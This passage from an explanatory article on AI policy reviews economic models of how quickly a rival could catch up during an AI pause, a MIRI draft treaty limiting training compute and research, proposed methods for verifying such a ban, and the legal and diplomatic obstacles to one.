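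However, delaying a release does not slow the technology, because the company could still use the stronger model to build the next one, which is the part of AI development that worries Amodei most. Delay gives the public and people who defend computer systems more time to prepare, but it helps safety researchers inside the company less than a slowdown would.

### Gan's model of catching up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out how a follower closes the gap once a leader stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures ability on a scale from 0, an AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower at −0.0585, so the gap is 0.0585. The follower advances in two ways:

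monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × remaining gap

The second part is diffusion, which at the start adds about 0.0062 a month to the follower's level. Its own research adds 0.0014, for a total of 0.0076. At that speed, the follower would catch a halted leader in less than eight months, but it slows down as it catches up because there is less left to copy. The table shows what happens if the follower's own research stays constant.

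| Months after the leader halts | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0585 | 0.0014 | 0.0062 |
| 6 | 0.0246 | 0.0014 | 0.0026 |
| 12 | 0.0068 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.0014 | 0 |

The follower closes more than half the gap in the first six months, but it needs another ten for the rest. Gan gives a formula for the total:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) ÷ *d*

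Here *G* is the gap when the leader halts, *a* is the follower's monthly gain from its own research and *d* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower initially gains 4.4 times as much from diffusion as from its own research. Adding 1 to this ratio and taking the natural logarithm gives about 1.69, and dividing that by 0.106 gives a catch-up time of about 16 months. Without diffusion, the follower would need about 41 months to close the gap of 0.0585 at about 0.00141 a month.

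A real follower would probably speed up its research, because it would keep adding chips and its better models would help with the work. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that this doubles a laboratory's capacity for research every year. Under these assumptions, the catch-up time falls from 16 months to 12, or from 41 months to about 20 without diffusion.

In Gan's model, a leader that is six months ahead can stop for 12 months before the follower catches up. Gan took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and then chose values for research and diffusion that would produce them. The 12 months is therefore not independent support for a unilateral pause. With the values Gan chose, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. That figure also follows from the scenario, so it isn't evidence that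 China gets four-fifths of its progress from the United States.

The calculation shows how much of a follower's progress would have to come from diffusion for it to catch up in 12 months. In a simpler version with steady research, the share is 94 per cent for a follower four months behind and 58 per cent for one eight months behind. The Institute for Progress's estimate doesn't show which figure is right, because it measures how much of a lead distillation recovers, not how much of China's monthly progress comes from diffusion.

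Slowing down is safer for the leader than stopping. The follower can never overtake a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, because the follower gains from diffusion only while it is behind. With Gan's numbers, a leader could stay ahead by using just under 1 per cent of its compute to make models more capable, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. At half a per cent, the follower would overtake it in about 20 months. The threshold is so low because Gan's follower does research at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed, even when the two have equally good models. Slowing down would still shrink the lead, leaving less time for a complete halt later.

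The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan's scenario is a very dangerous one, in which two countries racing at full speed have an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule that slowed only the leader whenever the danger rose above a set level would raise this to 97 per cent, because it would take effect late, when models were most powerful, and let a less careful follower catch up. If the leader instead halted completely for 12 months and spent the time on safety research, the chance would fall to 29 per cent. These percentages are not forecasts, and they assume that all danger ends once either country reaches the top of the scale.

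Gan also tests ways to give the leader more time. Halving diffusion would raise the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would raise it to 13.5. Better security at AI companies would mainly reduce diffusion, and chip controls would mainly slow the follower's research. He does not estimate what either change would cost or assess whether a government could achieve it.

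### When the lead would run out

In Gan's scenario, a one-year halt would use up the US lead, and the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for could go well beyond it. Amodei wants to gain that time by slowing development, which would use up the lead more gradually. But if safety research needed a two-year halt and the United States halted alone, China would probably pass it under any of these estimates.

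The time would also be shorter if the rival were stronger. Gan keeps the lag at six months but assumes that the follower gets less of its progress from diffusion and more from its own research.

| Share of follower's initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 81 per cent | 12.0 months |
| 61 per cent | 9.1 months |
| 41 per cent | 7.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months |

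If China gained enough chips to do more of its own research, it would move down this table even if its models stayed six months behind. A government that wanted the option of slowing AI later would therefore have a reason to keep limiting chip sales now.

Chinese developers could also move down the table by changing how they work. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two accounts of his reasons. *The Information* reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House, while the Chinese outlet *LatePost* reported that he thought copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek similarly warned in 2024 that without more original work China would "forever be a follower". His company had already found a way to reduce the memory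 models need.

So far, most of this originality has gone into building cheaper versions of products that Americans launched first. An American halt might change that, because Chinese developers with nothing new to copy would have more reason to try their own ideas. China has the people to do this. By one measure, more than half the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many of them work in the United States. Of 100 such researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to research cited by Qian. They stayed while American laboratories had the best chips and the most exciting work. A long halt might persuade some to leave, much as the 2001 funding limit led some American stem cell scientists to work with partners abroad.

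If someone stole the leader's best model, the lead would end at once. The danger is greatest if companies delay releases without slowing their research, because they would then hold models far better than any on sale. A thief would gain everything the delay was supposed to keep from China, and the company might not find out for months.

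## Treaty proposals to restrict AI research

Some treaty proposals would restrict AI research as well as hardware, because a country can also advance by finding better methods for the chips it already has. If the United States and China halted AI development together, neither would have to fear that the other was catching up, provided each could confirm that the other had stopped, which it could not do by counting chips alone.

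In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It contains the text of a treaty and a commentary on each article. The four want to stop everyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) until somebody knows how to make it safe. They fear that it would otherwise cause human extinction, and they think a halt may have to last for decades.

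### Limits on training and chips

The draft bans any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and developers may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. A lower cap of 10²³ applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty.

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times what the treaty would allow. The 2025 proposal would let people keep using R1 and other existing models, on the grounds that running them was unlikely to bring superintelligence much closer.

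Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s provide would have to keep the chips in a declared building under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners would retain ownership of their chips, though some with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. One reason for the threshold is that 16 H100s would need about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations.

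Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 such chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that runs the treaty by consensus. A country under suspicion would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Council would have to agree to each inspection, which seems to let either power block inspections in its own territory. Both could still rely on their own satellites and spies.

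Under the draft treaty, members could not normally sell AI chips to non-members. If anyone tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, if those failed, take "drastic actions". The draft justifies these actions as self-defence, even before an attack has occurred.

### Why chip limits alone would not last

Much of the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose follows nuclear and chemical arms control. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they think the treaty would fail without it, because better AI methods would weaken any limit on chips. If those methods kept cutting the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the treaty's limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong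 in any case.

Steady progress would give governments some warning, but a single discovery might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips than today's, and a treaty that relied on controlling chips would then have little effect.

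Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, has since considered which losses of control governments could reverse. A state that refuses inspectors can change its mind. Chips are hard to bring back under control once they have spread into unknown hands. New methods are almost impossible to withdraw, and so is a dangerous model, because no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Since the point of no return may pass unnoticed, Barnett wants governments to act early so that restraint remains possible.

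### Controlled research and banned research

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on training AI outside monitored data centres, on designing better AI chips and on improving how factories make them.

An international office would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. The draft lets the office set the boundary and move it as the field changes. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the office review it. Member states could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

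Officials would often struggle to apply that distinction in advance. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, which looks like a particular application. An official reading their plans might well have let them proceed, just as McMillan and Abelson saw no reason in 1940 to hold back their paper on element 93. The draft provides a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries, but several people may know the result before anyone files a report.

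### Twenty-eight ways to check

Research is harder to monitor than plutonium production because two people can come up with an idea in conversation, without leaving the kind of traces that inspectors can measure at a plutonium plant. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) still identifies 28 methods, sorted into four groups, that might help governments check whether others are obeying a research ban. It takes no position on which research governments should ban.

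Eight of the methods concern secret projects. Scher puts whistleblowing first. The US securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Whistleblowing would work best against large projects, because more people would know about them.

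Another 12 apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, such as today's leading AI companies. An AI program could read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, so that foreign inspectors would not see its commercial secrets. Both sides would have to trust the program, and inspectors would need proof that it had read all the code.

Five more would check how people use chips that governments already know about. Before a training run, inspectors could review the code and reject any important new method. This would make the research results hard to use in the largest data centres, though it would not reveal who had done the research.

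The other three are meant to stop dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading, and Scher accepts that they are not verification in the usual sense. Governments could, for example, ban companies from training models that can do AI research. A rule could limit computer code to 5 per cent of the training data, though that would probably also make the models worse at ordinary programming.

Scher's ranking is an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks. Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews quickly, but they would need better technology to check what chips are doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already found that most of the methods they examined needed years of work. They thought physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. For instance, inspectors could restrict the connections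 between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little to train a large model efficiently.

### Small experiments and scarce experts

The strongest evidence against verification comes from an earlier study by Barnett, which Scher summarises. Barnett examined the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that about half of them took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size, and the draft would let anyone own twice as many H100s without monitoring. To prevent discoveries like these, a treaty would have to rely on monitoring people rather than chips.

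But developers report that many ideas that work well in a small model fail in a large one, and some of the most important improvements have different effects at different scales. A secret project would therefore need more compute to find out which of its ideas were worth using, which would make it easier to detect. Nobody has established how much a shortage of compute would slow such research.

The number of people to watch depends on whom a government counts. Scher and colleagues give these rough figures:

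| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of one AI laboratory would trust to develop a leading model | Fewer than 150 |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people who matter to the most advanced AI research. A government could keep track of that many people, but AI researchers could not rely on knowing one another as the biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 did. The biologists' field was small enough for its leaders to meet in one conference centre.

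Automation would remove even this limit, because once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need chips but hardly any experts. Scher expects AI to be doing a large share of the work, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. But he thinks close monitoring of machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people. The 2025 draft describes its plan as probably sufficient if governments adopted it soon. Amodei says AI has since begun to speed up the development of its successors, so the plan may already be weaker than it was then.

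Governments would not have to catch everyone, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce effort on the most advanced AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls this estimate informal and speculative, and it depends on whether people expect governments to enforce the ban.

Much depends on where in that range the true figure lies. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, then at 10 per cent the compute needed for a given ability would still fall ninefold over 20 years, and the chip limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to fewer than two. At 1 per cent, the compute needed would fall by only about a fifth. Progress might slow less than effort if the remaining researchers were unusually able or had help from AI. Scher and Barnett both helped to write the draft treaty, so people with less at stake should check their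 estimates.

### Gan's agreement with a clock

Even if compliance could be checked reliably, the agreement would last only if both countries wanted it to. Gan has modelled a joint pause, using the same leader and follower as in his study of a unilateral halt, in which both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. The gap between their models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up faster. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years later. The leader would have that long to discover the cheating and respond.

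Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and gets no response in time receives 3.2, while the country it deceives gets 0.6. To deter cheating, monitoring has to make it no more attractive than cooperation:

detections needed per month = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ months available to respond

The logarithm is about 0.383. With 12 months available, the required rate is 0.032 a month, which gives a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. In the model, that chance is enough to deter cheating because a country that is caught ends up in a race, which it values much less than the agreement. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

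Monitoring also has a cost, which Gan sets at 27 times the monthly detection rate. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay for a detection rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056.

| Months into the pause | Months available to respond | Detections needed per month | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
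| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

After 18.9 months, the required rate exceeds what the countries will pay for. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold until month 31.8. The model stops applying then, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheating country could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

Gan chose illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. He assumes that the leader can respond as soon as it detects cheating. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement holds only until month 10.9. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in his simulation the leader could restart and still reach the most advanced AI first.

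An agreement between more equal rivals would be harder to sustain. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and did not need to copy it, the agreement could not begin at the original monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost. Both countries could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors verify this. In Gan's example, this makes cooperation more valuable and extends the agreement to month 25.5.

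As another possible remedy, the MIRI draft would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If total compute stopped growing, the response time in Gan's model would stop shrinking. Without such a limit, the model gives good reason to doubt that a halt could last decades.

### Free speech, passports and surveillance

American law would make a research ban difficult even if the president wanted one. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too. Classifying AI research to prevent its publication would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. American courts presume such bans unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

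Immediate harm would be hard to prove for a superintelligence that does not yet exist, whereas the article in the *Progressive* case concerned an existing weapon. The judges in *Bernstein* and *Junger* treated even source code as protected speech. A treaty would not avoid the problem, because it can't override the US Constitution. China's government faces no comparable obstacle in its courts, so it could impose a ban more easily, but foreigners would find it harder to see whether researchers there were obeying it.

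Limits on chips and training runs would be easier to defend than limits on research. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models would probably survive a free speech challenge, though Congress would have to pass a law to create the system. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin restricting research by controlling its funding and publication. Funding rules have worked in biology, but private companies pay for most of the leading AI research, so cutting off government grants would do little.

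Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, suggests that if a country banned AI research, researchers might emigrate and investors might move their money to a country that still allowed it. To prevent this, the government might have to restrict travel and investment abroad, as China already does to some extent.

The draft partly addresses this problem by requiring member states to stop their citizens from supporting banned research abroad. Member states could also monitor where former AI researchers worked. The draft also cites a centre set up in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying researchers to stay would be much more acceptable than taking their passports, but the Soviet scientists had lost their livelihoods, while AI companies now offer leading researchers enormous sums. Barnett accepts that tracking researchers would fail if they moved to countries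 that refused to cooperate.

Those who stayed would face extensive surveillance. The draft provides for interviews, employment checks and foreign auditors inside some organisations. Scher's list adds monitoring software on work computers and lie detectors, though scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening staff. He warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

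Scher and colleagues reply that racing ahead is a greater threat to freedom, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. This reply is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. A scientist who doubts that timeline would be giving up privacy now to prevent something that may never happen.

The halt would also deprive everyone of beneficial AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets, as the proposal acknowledges. Doctors could keep using existing models and researchers could still build specialised ones, but they could not benefit from the next general improvement, and even permitted projects might have to wait for official review. A 20-year halt would sacrifice far more useful work than the seven-month pause that most biologists observed in the 1970s.

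### Would a full stop be easier to enforce?

Some supporters of a halt argue that a simple ban would be easier to enforce than partial regulation. Scher gives this some support, noting that if a treaty banned all new training, inspectors would only have to tell whether chips were training a model or running one. Most realistic bans on research would require much finer judgements. Barnett adds that governments would need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI as to halt it. A regulator who approved some advanced models would also have to know which were safe, and Scher and colleagues think nobody can yet judge that for superintelligence.

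The argument is convincing for large training runs but much less convincing for research. Small experiments would be just as hard to find under a total ban, and officials would still have to decide what counted as AI research. A total ban would also stop medical and scientific projects that the MIRI draft deliberately permits. The draft is a compromise that allows medium-sized training runs and controlled research, and its inspectors would have to make many of the difficult judgements that a total ban would avoid.

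### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have an official dialogue on AI, but admitting each other's inspectors would be a much bigger step. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept a halt. Many American officials have treated AI development as a race between the two countries. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that could match people at most mental tasks.

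In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. They warn that a race could lead to war or loss of control over AI, and that the United States might not win.

MIRI's researchers accept that governments will not sign their treaty soon and propose reaching it in stages. The first stage would be measures to build confidence and share information, which the two governments could discuss without first agreeing to ban any research.
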